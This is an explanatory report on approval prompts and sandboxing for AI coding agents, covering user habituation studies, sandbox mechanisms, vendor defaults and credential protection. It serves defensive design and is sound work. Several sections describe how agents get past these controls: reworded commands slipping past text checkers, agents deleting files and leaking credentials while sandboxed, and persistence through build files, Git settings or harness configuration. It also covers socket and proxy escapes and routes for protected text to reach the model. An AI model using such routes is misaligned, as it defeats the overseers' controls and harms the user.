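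Not all of the remaining 40% reflects carelessness. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that people will read prompts more carefully if they get fewer. In a second group of 44, a model let eight of the required actions through, so participants saw only ten prompts, including all seven for unrequested actions. They approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the first group. A third group of 35 set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison with this third group is weaker because Yan added people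 to it after the random assignment had ended, and their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't replace measuring what they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which followed 36 people as they oversaw agents, reports that they ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Both studies concern checking an agent's work rather than answering approval prompts, but a user who feels in control of the prompts could be wrong in the same way.

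### Whether attention wears off

The sessions in the two prompt studies were too short to show fatigue over weeks of use, and most evidence on it comes from other kinds of dialogs and warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs by reflex when they resemble familiar boilerplate. They also cite a large 2013 field study of browser security warnings by Akhawe and Felt, who found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, so the reflex may be common but not inevitable. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) points to two older findings, that attention declines during sustained monitoring and that people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. Approval prompts are much like that alarm if 99 in 100 are harmless.

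The closest long-term data on coding agents concern pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project member reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same repositories fell over the same period.

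This looks like habituation, but the reviewers may also have learned correctly that the agents had improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule that out. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews. These findings may not carry over to approval prompts, because reviewers approved only about a third of the pull requests and could take hours over each one.

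Developers' own accounts suggest that their attention slips. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time. In the screening questions for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, though that is a very small group.

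*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code were only slightly less likely to do so (61%) than the rest (67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

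People do, however, review some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 21% often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet and connected tools. Of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. A single approval rate averages over all requests, so it could hide careful review of the few that matter most, or poor review of a test command that looks routine but isn't.

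### What waiting costs

While a prompt is open, the agent does nothing that depends on the answer. The idle time in a session is

idle time = actions × share prompted × mean delay,

where the delay runs from the moment the prompt appears to the moment the user answers. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, the harness asks about half of them, and the user takes 30 seconds each time. The agent waits for 200 × 0.5 × 30 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. With 84% fewer prompts, the reduction that Anthropic reports for its sandbox, 16 prompts remain and the wait falls to 8 minutes.

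Thirty seconds per prompt is a guess, but a plausible one. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, and the medians in the study by Hossain and colleagues ranged from 16 to 39 seconds. All of those people were sitting at the screen with nothing else to do. The medians also show how much time better prompts would take. At the median times, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the shortest design and 64 minutes with the full log.

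A mean delay of 30 seconds is unrealistic if the user sometimes leaves. One prompt that goes unanswered for an hour changes the result more than all the others together:

| Session | Prompts | Idle time |
|---|---|---|
| User always present | 100 | 50 min |
| User always present, 84% fewer prompts | 16 | 8 min |
| One prompt waits an hour | 100 | 110 min |
| One prompt waits an hour, 84% fewer prompts | 16 | 68 min |

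With the absence included, removing 84% of the prompts removes only 38% of the idle time. For someone who starts a long job before lunch, the number of prompts matters less than whether there are any. A harness could reduce this idle time by letting the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Running several agents in parallel reduces the time lost to waiting, since one can work while another waits for approval, but the prompts can queue up for the user. If each agent works for a minute between prompts and each answer takes the user 30 seconds, one user can keep at most three agents busy. A fourth would lengthen the queue without getting more done. With 84% fewer prompts, each agent would work for a little over six minutes between them, and the same user could in theory supervise thirteen if they did nothing else all day.

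Most developers have other work to do, and the formula counts only the agent's time. The reviewer loses the time needed to decide and to get back into their own work. If deciding takes 16 seconds and getting back takes a minute (an assumption), 100 prompts take the reviewer about 127 minutes, far more than the 50 minutes that the agent waits in the first example. Of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding mentally. Those who found it harder to monitor agents alongside other tasks tended to report less satisfaction with their work.

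### What the 84% figure can and can't show

In *Beyond permission prompts*, published on 20 October 2025 to introduce sandboxing in Claude Code, Anthropic says that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal usage. The company doesn't say how many employees this covers, how long it measured, or whether they did the same kind of work with and without the sandbox. The reduction could differ for outside users, whose projects may need access outside the sandbox more often.

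The figure is useful evidence of fewer interruptions, but it doesn't measure safety, because a harness that approved everything would remove 100% of the prompts. The argument for the word "safely" depends on the design of the boundary, and it is reasonable because the operating system also limits the child processes that a prompt never shows. But the agent can still delete files inside the workspace without asking, and a prompt might have stopped some of those deletions.

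Anthropic could learn more by publishing the approval rate for the prompts that remain. Suppose users would refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts, and the sandbox removes 840 of the 1,000. If users would have approved all 840, the 70 refusals are among the remaining 160 prompts, and the approval rate falls from 93% to 56%. If the rate stays at 93%, about 59 refusals were among the removed prompts, and somebody should check whether the sandbox blocks the actions those users would have refused.

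### How waiting leads users to switch prompts off

Every approval prompt delays the agent, but the user benefits only when a prompt stops something harmful. If one request in 100 is harmful and each prompt takes 30 seconds, the agent waits an average of 50 minutes per harmful request. If the user catches 45% of harmful requests, as the volunteers with the shortest prompt did, the wait rises to about 110 minutes per harmful action stopped. That delay is worthwhile if the action would have wiped a drive, but not if version control could have restored the file in ten seconds. Users notice the delay but can't see how much damage the action would have done.

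Many people respond to approval prompts by giving broader permission than they need. Thirteen of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. Others turn the prompts off altogether, which Claude Code permits through a setting that Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Zhong and colleagues explain that these users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. An interviewee who sometimes bypasses prompts told Salerno and colleagues that being asked defeats the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

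A harness that asks about too much can end up giving less protection than one that asks rarely, because developers who switch prompts off lose the useful ones too. Some developers compromise by approving most actions in advance while keeping credentials or particular commands off-limits. Others rely on isolation. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of their interviewees paid less attention to prompts there because they trusted the sandbox. Whether that trust is justified depends on what the sandbox lets the agent reach.

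## Allowing only listed paths through the operating system

With a path allowlist, the harness starts a command under a set of limits, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, applies them each time a program tries to open or change a file. The harness therefore doesn't have to work out what the command will do. Programs can reach files only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, and a compiler, a shell script and a test runner all use the same ones.

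Linux and macOS have different tools for setting such limits. Most coding agents rely on these instead of inventing their own.

### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Bubblewrap is a small program that runs another program inside namespaces, which are private versions of resources that processes normally share. One of these, the mount namespace, gives the program a private view of the file tree. This view starts empty, and bubblewrap attaches directories from the real tree to it as read-only or writable bind mounts. A bind mount isn't a copy, so changing a file in a writable one changes the real file. The program can't see any directory that bubblewrap leaves out.

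A coding agent's sandbox usually mounts the whole file tree as read-only, then mounts the workspace again on top as writable. It can add another read-only mount inside the workspace to protect, for example, the directory where Git stores the project's history.

Ordinary users normally can't rearrange mounts, so Bubblewrap creates a user namespace, where it has administrator rights over the private view but no new rights over the real system. According to the *Sandboxing* documentation for Zed, a code editor with its own agent, attackers have misused this kernel feature, and Ubuntu has restricted it since version 23.10. Some users therefore have to install a security profile before the sandbox will start.

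Landlock achieves a similar result without changing which files a process can see. The process gives the kernel a list of actions to control, such as writing, creating and deleting files, and the directories under which each action is still allowed. The kernel then refuses those actions everywhere else, even where the user's ordinary file permissions would allow them. Zhong and colleagues point out that a process can tighten its Landlock rules later but can't loosen them, while mounts can expose more paths but can't hide one that is already visible. A harness that sandboxes each command separately can avoid both problems by applying a new policy to the next command.

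Landlock's coverage depends on the kernel version. Cursor's *Terminal* specifies Linux 6.2 or later, which introduced the third version of Landlock. That version can restrict truncation, which means shortening or emptying an existing file. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes a sandbox that uses whichever version the machine supports, so the same list of paths can protect less on an older system.

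Seccomp filters system calls. Before the kernel carries out a call, a small filter checks the call's number and numerical arguments. Seccomp can't implement a path allowlist, because a call passes only the memory address of a file name, and the filter can't read the name stored there. But it can block some ways around an allowlist. In Claude Code, it blocks Unix-domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A container service such as Docker listens on one of these sockets, and a command that could reach it might get the service to change files outside the sandbox. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described the seccomp filter as optional and said that a Linux sandbox without it left these sockets open. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp together by default.

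### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, a list of rules that allow or deny operations such as writing beneath a certain path or opening a network connection. It passes the profile to sandbox-exec, which starts the command under those rules. The command runs with the ordinary file tree, but the kernel blocks any operation the profile doesn't permit.

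Zed's profile also limits which system services a command can contact. It doesn't allow contact with the services that can launch programs outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record audio.

Anthropic's published sandbox runtime can protect particular files inside a writable directory, but macOS and Linux apply this protection at different times. macOS checks the rule at each write, so the rule also covers a Git repository that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't protect anything created later in the session.

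Both face the problem that a path is only a name. An agent with write access to a directory can replace a file there with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the sandbox approved only the name, the approval might then apply to the wrong file. Zed handles this on Linux by opening each approved path in advance and holding on to the underlying file object.

That method isn't guaranteed to work for files on a Windows drive reached through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Zed's developers tried to exploit this and failed, but they found no documentation ruling out an exploit. On Windows, Claude Code and Cursor need WSL for their sandboxes, while Codex also has one that runs directly on Windows. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, judged in July 2026 that sandboxing agents was much more experimental on Windows than elsewhere.

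### Child processes and reworded commands

The kernel attaches these limits to a process, whatever command started it. Any process it starts in turn, including one running a setup script that nobody has read in years, receives the same limits, and loading a different program doesn't remove them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit the limits.

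This removes the main difficulty with command denylists. Every program that can delete a file has to do it through the kernel, which applies the same rules whichever program makes the request and however the agent worded the command. Codex's read-only sandbox therefore stopped the argument cases that Li had used to get past the text checkers.

Only a sandboxed process's descendants inherit its restrictions, though. A program already running outside the sandbox keeps its own rights and may use them on behalf of a sandboxed command that contacts it. Sandbox designers therefore block access to sockets and system services as well as files.

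### A test run inside the sandbox

Suppose a developer named Ana has a project in `/home/ana/shop`. Her agent's commands may write there and in `/tmp`, read everything, and use no network. On Linux with bubblewrap, a test command then runs as follows:

1. The harness starts bubblewrap and gives it the policy and the command.
2. Bubblewrap attaches the file tree read-only, the project as writable and an empty temporary directory at `/tmp`. It then starts the shell, which starts the test runner.
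3. The test runner creates a report in `/home/ana/shop/reports`. The kernel finds that this path lies on a writable mount, checks Ana's ordinary file permissions and creates the file. The report appears in her real project immediately.
4. A test saves some scratch data in `/tmp`, which also works. In Zed on Linux, this directory is empty again at the next tool call, so a later command that expects the data won't find it.
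5. A setup script tries to add a line to `/home/ana/.bashrc`, one of the shell's startup files. This path lies on a read-only mount. The kernel refuses to open the file for writing and returns an error code, and the file stays as it was.

Most scripts would print the error as "Read-only file system". Landlock's refusals usually appear as "Permission denied" and Seatbelt's as "Operation not permitted". The harness sends the model whatever the script printed, along with the rest of the test output.

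None of these messages mentions a sandbox, and programs also print "Permission denied" when a file has the wrong owner, so the model may try to repair something that isn't broken. If the script ignores the error, the model sees no message, and a test may fail later for no obvious reason. Cursor makes the cause easier to find by setting an environment variable in every sandboxed process, which scripts can check. Some harnesses also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox after a person or a classifier has reviewed it.

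If the agent tries to add the same line with a different program, it gets the same error. But it can still read `.bashrc` and Ana's SSH key, because the policy restricts only writing.

### Why file limits need network limits

A program that can read an SSH key and open a network connection can send the key to anyone. A sandbox that doesn't restrict reading therefore relies on its network limits to prevent leaks. Anthropic warns that an agent that can write anywhere might alter system files to regain network access, so the network limits also depend on limits on writing.

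The simplest limit is to give commands no network access, which is the default in Codex. On Linux, a network namespace can do this by giving the command a private network with no outside connection. But a project's tests may need to download a package first, so several harnesses offer a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the command. Claude Code's sandbox blocks all connections that don't go through the proxy. The command sends the proxy a host name, which the proxy checks against a list of permitted domains that is empty at first. If the name is on the list, the proxy connects to the host and passes data in both directions. Otherwise, Claude Code prompts the user or, in auto mode, has the classifier review the hosts that the command needs.

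The proxy sees the name of the host but not what the command sends, because nearly all web traffic is encrypted. A permitted site that accepts uploads is therefore a way out for stolen data, and Anthropic gives GitHub as an example of a domain broad enough to cause this problem. Cursor published a built-in list of 98 entries in May 2026, and it included GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anybody can open an account. (Cursor described the network as blocked by default, but also gave as the default a mode that adds this list to the user's own. It is worth checking which one applies.)

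The host name also comes from the program inside the sandbox, so that program may be able to name a permitted host and connect to a different one. Anthropic advises anyone worried about this to use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Internal addresses need separate treatment because a command that can reach them might contact a company's private services, or the address from which a cloud machine fetches its own credentials. Codex's proxy and Cursor's sandbox both block internal addresses by default. OpenAI says its check of which address a permitted domain name resolves to is only a best effort, because the address can change between the check and the connection. Users also have to turn on Codex's proxy. If they give commands network access without it, the commands can connect to any outside host.

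Some programs ignore proxies. Zed warns that SSH and FTP clients may fail even after the user approves the host, which is safe but inconvenient.

A proxy can also keep a secret out of the sandbox. According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can show a command a placeholder instead of an access token, and the proxy substitutes the real token in requests to hosts that the user has permitted. The command never holds the token, but it can still misuse the account that the token gives access to.

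The sandbox doesn't limit what the harness sends to the model, so the contents of any file the agent reads still go to the company running the model.

### Defaults in six products

Vendors change their defaults often, so each row below gives the date of its documentation. The Claude Code row combines several of Anthropic's pages with Soldani's handbook, which he checked against the official documentation on 12 November 2026. The Gemini CLI row comes from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses. In the last column, hooks are commands that the harness runs at set points in a session, and MCP servers are programs that give the agent extra tools.

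| Product | Sandbox by default | Writable paths | Readable paths | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (June–November 2026) | Off | Working directory, a per-user temporary directory, directories the user adds | Nearly the whole computer | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers |
| Codex (June 2026) | On | Workspace and temporary directories, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Broad, unless a profile denies a path | Web search and connected apps, which have separate controls; commands that an allow rule matches |
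| Cursor (May–November 2026) | On | Workspace and temporary directories, except protected settings | Whole system | Tools other than the shell; commands on the user's allowlist |
| Gemini CLI (2026) | Off; uses Docker | Depends on the directories shared with the container | The container's own files and shared directories | Not reported |
| Visual Studio Code (November 2026) | Off | Configured paths | Configured paths, with SSH keys protected | Built-in read, edit and write tools |
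| Zed (August 2026) | On | Open projects, except Git's own files; a temporary location | Most of the file system | Every tool except the terminal and web fetching; language servers |

Zed doesn't explicitly say that its sandbox is on by default, but it documents a setting for turning it off and none for turning it on. Codex limits writing to the workspace and turns network access off by default, according to both OpenAI's June documentation and UT Austin course slides dated September 2026.

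Four of the six products let commands read nearly everything. Their sandboxes apply a path allowlist only to writing, so they stop a command from changing a secret in the home directory but not from reading it. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* from November 2026 includes a setting, off by default, that confines reading to the workspace and paths the user lists. NVIDIA's policy is closer to a full allowlist. It permits reading in a few system directories and writing in the sandbox's own directory, `/tmp` and one harmless device file.

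Network defaults also vary. Visual Studio Code's sandbox doesn't block outbound connections by default, so the user has to restrict them separately. Zed blocks them until the user approves a request.

A sandbox that is on by default may still fail to start, for example if bubblewrap is missing or the kernel is too old. As of June 2026, Claude Code then showed a warning, which is easy to miss among hundreds of lines of output, and ran commands without a sandbox unless the user had changed a setting. Zed may do the same. Cursor asks for approval before running commands on a Linux machine whose kernel lacks the necessary features. Kilo's *Sandboxing* describes a harness that refuses to run the affected tool. Only Kilo's approach follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults without relying on a person.

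The last column matters most when the agent runs unattended. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not hooks or local MCP servers, which still run with all the user's rights. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work, even in auto mode, and recommends putting the whole agent inside a boundary for such work.

### What containers and virtual machines share with the host

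Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a preview release, can use Seatbelt or bubblewrap to confine the whole agent, meaning the harness and everything it starts. The policy has to permit more than one for a single test command, because the agent must reach its model provider over the network and write to its settings directory, which is in the home directory.

The alternatives are containers and virtual machines. A container gives a program its own file tree, built from an image that holds the tools a project needs. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system.

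| | Kernel | File tree | Usually shared with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The host's, with limits | Installed programs, settings, caches |
| Container | The host's | Its own | The project and any credentials passed in |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Its own | Hardware, and often a copy of the project |

(On macOS and Windows, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel instead of the host's.)

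Scott Logic describes process sandboxes as weaker isolation than containers but less work to set up. The claim about isolation needs some qualification, because Linux containers use much the same kernel features as bubblewrap, and a serious kernel bug could let a program out of either. The practical advantage of a container is that it starts without the user's files, and someone has to add each directory it may see. Sharing the whole home directory with the container removes most of that advantage. A process sandbox can also hide the home directory, but few do so by default.

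Virtual machines protect better against kernel bugs because a program that takes over the kernel inside one still has to break out of the virtual machine. Anthropic recommends them where a security policy requires a separate kernel.

These boundaries don't protect what the user puts inside them. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. An agent also needs some access to services outside the boundary, such as the code host and the issue tracker. Scott Logic observes that a team can easily end up giving a well-isolated agent most of the developer's privileges.

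The methods can be combined by running each command in a process sandbox inside a container. But bubblewrap may not work in a container that lacks the necessary kernel permissions. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which Anthropic advises using only when the container already provides enough isolation.

### What an agent can still do inside its limits

Zed says it designed its sandbox to be "totally unbreakable", even by an attacker who controls the project's files, while Microsoft says Visual Studio Code's sandbox isn't a standalone security boundary. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Zed is describing an aim for the boundary itself, and an agent can do a lot of harm without crossing it.

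An agent restricted to listed paths can still destroy the project. It needs write access to the workspace to do its job, and the kernel can't distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting valuable files and leaking credentials from the project directory while a sandbox was active.

Git can restore some of this if the agent hasn't damaged the repository's history. Codex and Zed make Git's directory read-only, which protects earlier commits but prevents the agent from making new ones inside the sandbox. Cursor protects only Git's hooks and a few Git settings files, so its agent can commit but could also damage the history. Git can't restore uncommitted work under either approach.

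The other problem is that a sandbox limits a process, but the files that process writes remain after it ends. If someone later runs one of these files outside the sandbox, it runs with all of that person's rights. Zed's documentation describes several ways this can happen. An agent can change a build file that the developer next uses in an ordinary terminal. It can add code that the editor's language server, the program that analyses the project, executes automatically. It can also write settings that tell Git to run a program. Because some shells call Git every time they display a prompt, that program might run without the developer deliberately starting anything.

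Harness settings carry the same risk. If a sandboxed session can write to the files that Claude Code loads its hooks and MCP servers from, whatever it adds may run without a sandbox at the next launch. Claude Code's shell sandbox therefore blocks changes to its own settings files, but users of the sandbox runtime have to deny some configuration paths themselves.

Such protections amount to a denylist of files inside the writable area, so they can have gaps too. Cursor's list covers its own settings and those of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code. The list OpenAI published in June 2026 covered Git's directory and two directories for agent settings, `.codex` and `.agents`. No list can include the build file or the tests, because the developer asked the agent to change them.

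A person therefore has to check these files before running them. Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them, but many developers build the project or run its tests well before they commit, so a harmful change may take effect before the review. It is safer to review the changes before the first run outside the sandbox, or to keep running the project inside one. Soldani notes that a plain `git diff` leaves out the contents of new files, so the review has to include those too.

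## Keeping the agent out of the home directory

Ana's sandbox stopped a setup script from changing `.bashrc`, but the script could have read her SSH key. Her policy allows writes only to paths on an allowlist, but it allows reads from any path not on a denylist, and her denylist is empty. Claude Code's sandbox has similar defaults. As Anthropic explained in October 2026, it has no built-in list of credentials to block, so a key stays readable until someone adds it to the denylist.

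When an agent reads a file it shouldn't, the harm can be harder to repair than when it changes or deletes one. The user may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup. But if a command prints their SSH key, the harness sends the key to the company running the model along with the rest of the output, and the user can't take it back. If they notice, they can revoke the key and create another, but they have no similar way to limit the harm from disclosing a private letter.

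### Three designs for one home directory

Suppose `/home/ana` holds an SSH key, a token for a cloud service, a cache of downloaded packages and a Git configuration with Ana's name and email address. Her project is in `/home/ana/shop`. Next week she will install a hosting company's command-line program, which will save a login token somewhere in her home directory.

A developer could let commands read everything except named secrets, block reads of everything in HOME except named paths, or give the agent an empty substitute HOME and supply what it needs.

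| | All readable except named secrets | All refused except named paths | Substitute HOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key, cloud token | Refused if listed | Refused | Absent |
| Package cache | Readable | Readable if listed | Empty, or supplied separately |
| Git configuration | Readable | Readable if listed | A copy, if supplied |
| Next week's token | Readable | Refused, unless it lies under a listed path | Absent |
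| Who maintains the list | Someone who knows where programs keep secrets | Someone who adds a path when a tool fails | Someone who chooses and updates the supplied items |

Blocking only the named secrets breaks the least. Local builds and tests still run, but commands that need the cloud token fail, and Git can't use the SSH key to fetch or push. (On macOS, Git over SSH doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox anyway.) The list is also far shorter than a command denylist because it doesn't have to name programs. But if nobody adds the hosting company's token to the list next week, no error will reveal the omission.

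Refusing access to all of HOME breaks more. Git can't read Ana's name and email address, the package manager can't use its cache, and any compiler installed under HOME stops working. In *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, the software company makandra explains that it chose this design because it didn't want Claude Code reading its developers' documents. Its updated settings re-allow the project and the directories of two version managers, which install Ruby and Node.js under HOME. Both the original and updated settings also allow access to every Unix-domain socket, so a command might reach the refused files through a container service.

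The agent can't read the hosting company's token unless it is stored under a permitted path. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, keeps downloaded packages and a login token under the same directory by default, so a careful user permits only the subdirectories that a build needs.

Vendors can maintain part of the list. OpenAI's July 2026 documentation for Codex includes a profile that blocks access to the whole disk except the workspace and a minimal set of paths that Codex sets. An agent needs this minimal set because it can't work without reading the folders that hold common tools. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reading in home directories and on mounted volumes but leaves the working directories readable.

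A substitute home directory starts empty, so Ana might copy in a short Git configuration and add a separate package cache. Changing the HOME variable alone protects very little, though. A program can still open `/home/ana` by its full path, and OpenSSH finds its keys through the user's account record regardless of what HOME is set to. The sandbox also has to block access to the real directory or hide it.

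This design can also fail without an error message. A program that finds no settings may start with its defaults, so a test may pass for the agent and fail for Ana. Her new token stays in the real HOME, but if the agent logs in to a service, the token from that login is stored in the substitute. If Ana keeps the same substitute for months, it may collect enough tokens to need protecting too.

She also has to choose carefully what she shares with the agent. Terok is an open-source tool that runs agents in containers, and its developers describe how sharing whole configuration directories exposed the keys and tokens inside them to a compromised agent. NVIDIA's sandbox passes in only the credentials a user explicitly attaches.

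None of the three designs covers tokens in environment variables, which sandboxed commands normally inherit. Claude Code can remove variables before each sandboxed command, but someone has to list those variables too.

### The case for letting commands read everything

The best argument for letting the agent read most files is that development tools keep their files in many places, and hardly anybody knows in advance which ones a build will open. If refused reads break builds often enough, people will turn the sandbox off and lose the limits on writing as well. Blocking network access for commands doesn't make a readable key safe, because any command output that contains the key is still sent to the model.

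Most of the files that an ordinary build needs from HOME are installed tools, caches and settings. They are scattered, but Ana can name their directories and can often move them. For example, Git and pip, Python's package installer, each accept an environment variable that points to a different settings file or cache. If the agent has its own package cache, it has to download everything again, but it can't alter packages that Ana's other programs will use.

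This reply seems to me the stronger argument for a laptop with working credentials, but only if the list stays short enough to maintain.

 On a fresh virtual machine with no secrets in it, refusing reads gains very little.

### When two rules cover the same file

Refusing HOME and permitting a project inside it creates overlapping rules. Suppose Ana refuses `/home/ana`, allows `/home/ana/shop`, and refuses `/home/ana/shop/.env`, where the project keeps its passwords. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert recommends a similar configuration and warns that re-allowing a project brings every file in it back into reach. What commands can read then depends on how the product resolves the overlap:

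| File | Most specific path wins | Refusal always wins | Permission always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Source code in `shop` | Readable | Refused | Readable |
| `shop/.env` | Refused | Refused | Readable |

Only the first method gives Ana what she wants. Codex's permission profiles use it, and if two entries name the same path, refusal overrides writing and writing overrides reading. In Claude Code's sandbox, refused reads also override permitted ones, according to Anthropic's October documentation. But the University of Vermont said the opposite in a user guide updated on 31 August 2026, and that would leave `.env` readable. Claude Code may have changed in between, or the guide may be wrong. Ana can check by putting dummy text in a file covered by the same kind of rules and asking the agent to print it with a shell command.

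Ana's sandbox policy doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file tools, which use permission rules instead. In these rules a refusal always takes precedence, so, as Anthropic explains, an exception can't reopen a file inside a directory that is blocked as a whole. If Ana copied her sandbox policy into the permission rules, the file tools could no longer read her project. She can instead use the setting that blocks reads outside the working directories, which applies to both the file tools and sandboxed commands. She then needs only a permission rule that blocks `.env`, which Claude Code also adds to the sandbox's policy.

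Symbolic links complicate path rules because they give one file two paths. Claude Code allows a read through a link only if its permission rules permit both the link and its target, and refuses it if they deny either.

Patterns can also leave gaps. On Linux and Windows, Codex turns a pattern such as "every file ending in `.env`" into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how deep it searches. The list leaves out any secrets file below that depth, and probably any that a program creates later.

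Even a correct policy may not take effect. According to Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, Codex could read almost anything on the computer in April 2026, whatever the user configured. OpenAI's permission profiles were still in beta in July, so this may have changed. Codex also normally ignores these profiles if any settings file it loads contains the older sandbox option. A leftover sandbox option could explain Duke's finding, but this is only a guess.

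### Refusing a file and hiding it

A sandbox can block access to a file or make the file appear not to exist. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, reading a blocked credentials file returns "No such file or directory", according to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*. On macOS, the file remains in the directory tree, but the kernel blocks attempts to open it.

Both methods protect the contents equally well, but programs may respond differently. Many use their defaults when a settings file is missing, while some stop if the file exists but can't be opened. Hiding a file can therefore keep more tools working. It can also conceal file names, which sometimes reveal a client or a project. However, it makes the cause of a failure harder to find. A model that finds no credentials may try to create new ones, as if Ana had never logged in.

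### Placeholders and helpers outside the sandbox

Without the cloud token, the agent can't deploy Ana's project or run tests that use the service. Masking, the method Soldani describes, gives commands a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token. In Claude Code the placeholder lasts for one session, so if the agent leaks it, Ana doesn't have to replace the real token.

The proxy must decrypt a request to find the placeholder, and decryption requires an experimental setting. If that setting is off, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks. Ana can list the hosts that may receive each real token. If she doesn't, the proxy will supply the token to any host on the sandbox's list of permitted domains.

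Masking a file can fail more dangerously. The user can write a pattern to hide only the secret and leave the other settings readable, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux lets commands read the real file by default. Anthropic recommends blocking reads of the file entirely if the pattern might miss a secret. On macOS, Claude Code blocks reads instead of masking, so programs that need the file to log in don't work in the sandbox.

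Some services need more than a substitution. Programs that use Amazon's cloud sign each request with a secret key, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key. It can't do this for streaming uploads, so those uploads fail.

Docker's sandboxes also use a proxy on the user's computer to replace the login header in matching requests, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. Docker warns that one option for OAuth, a common login system, turns off this masking and sends the real token into the sandbox.

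A much older program, ssh-agent, does a similar job for SSH keys. It keeps the key and signs login requests for other programs. A sandboxed command can use it only through a Unix-domain socket, which the sandbox may block. If Ana allows access to that socket, the coding agent never receives the key, but it may be able to log in to any machine its commands can reach that accepts the key.

### Files that a compiler may read and an agent may not

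A proxy can keep a token out of the sandbox because only the remote server needs the real value, but a compiler needs the real contents of its source files. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes this problem in a flow solver, a program that simulates fluid motion. Such solvers can contain material and reaction models that a research group hasn't published or isn't licensed to share, and the solver won't build without them. Roy wanted Claude Code to edit the solver, build it and fix errors without the protected files reaching the language model.

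The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account, so a path rule that lets the compiler open a file also lets the agent's other commands open it. Likewise, if Ana let Git read her SSH key, the agent's other commands could read it.

Roy identified fifteen kinds of route by which protected text could reach the model, and classified how far Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox covered them in one working setup:

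| Covered by | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

All five uncovered routes use programs that the rules permit. Roy considers the compiler the most important, because it can print a source file as well as compile it.

These counts rest mostly on reasoning rather than testing. Roy's full table has 60 cells, one for each combination of fifteen routes and four mechanisms. The 30 cells for the container and the agent's written instructions follow automatically, because the container includes the protected files and the instructions enforce nothing. The counts above come from the other 30 cells, of which Roy read 4 from the rules, took 5 from Anthropic's documentation and inferred 21. In July 2026, Roy saw Claude Code refuse two of the routes on decoy files, but didn't run the other thirteen, and nobody else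 checked the classification. Testing could move some routes to another row, but it wouldn't change the main argument that a rule naming only a path can't distinguish the compiler from any other program.

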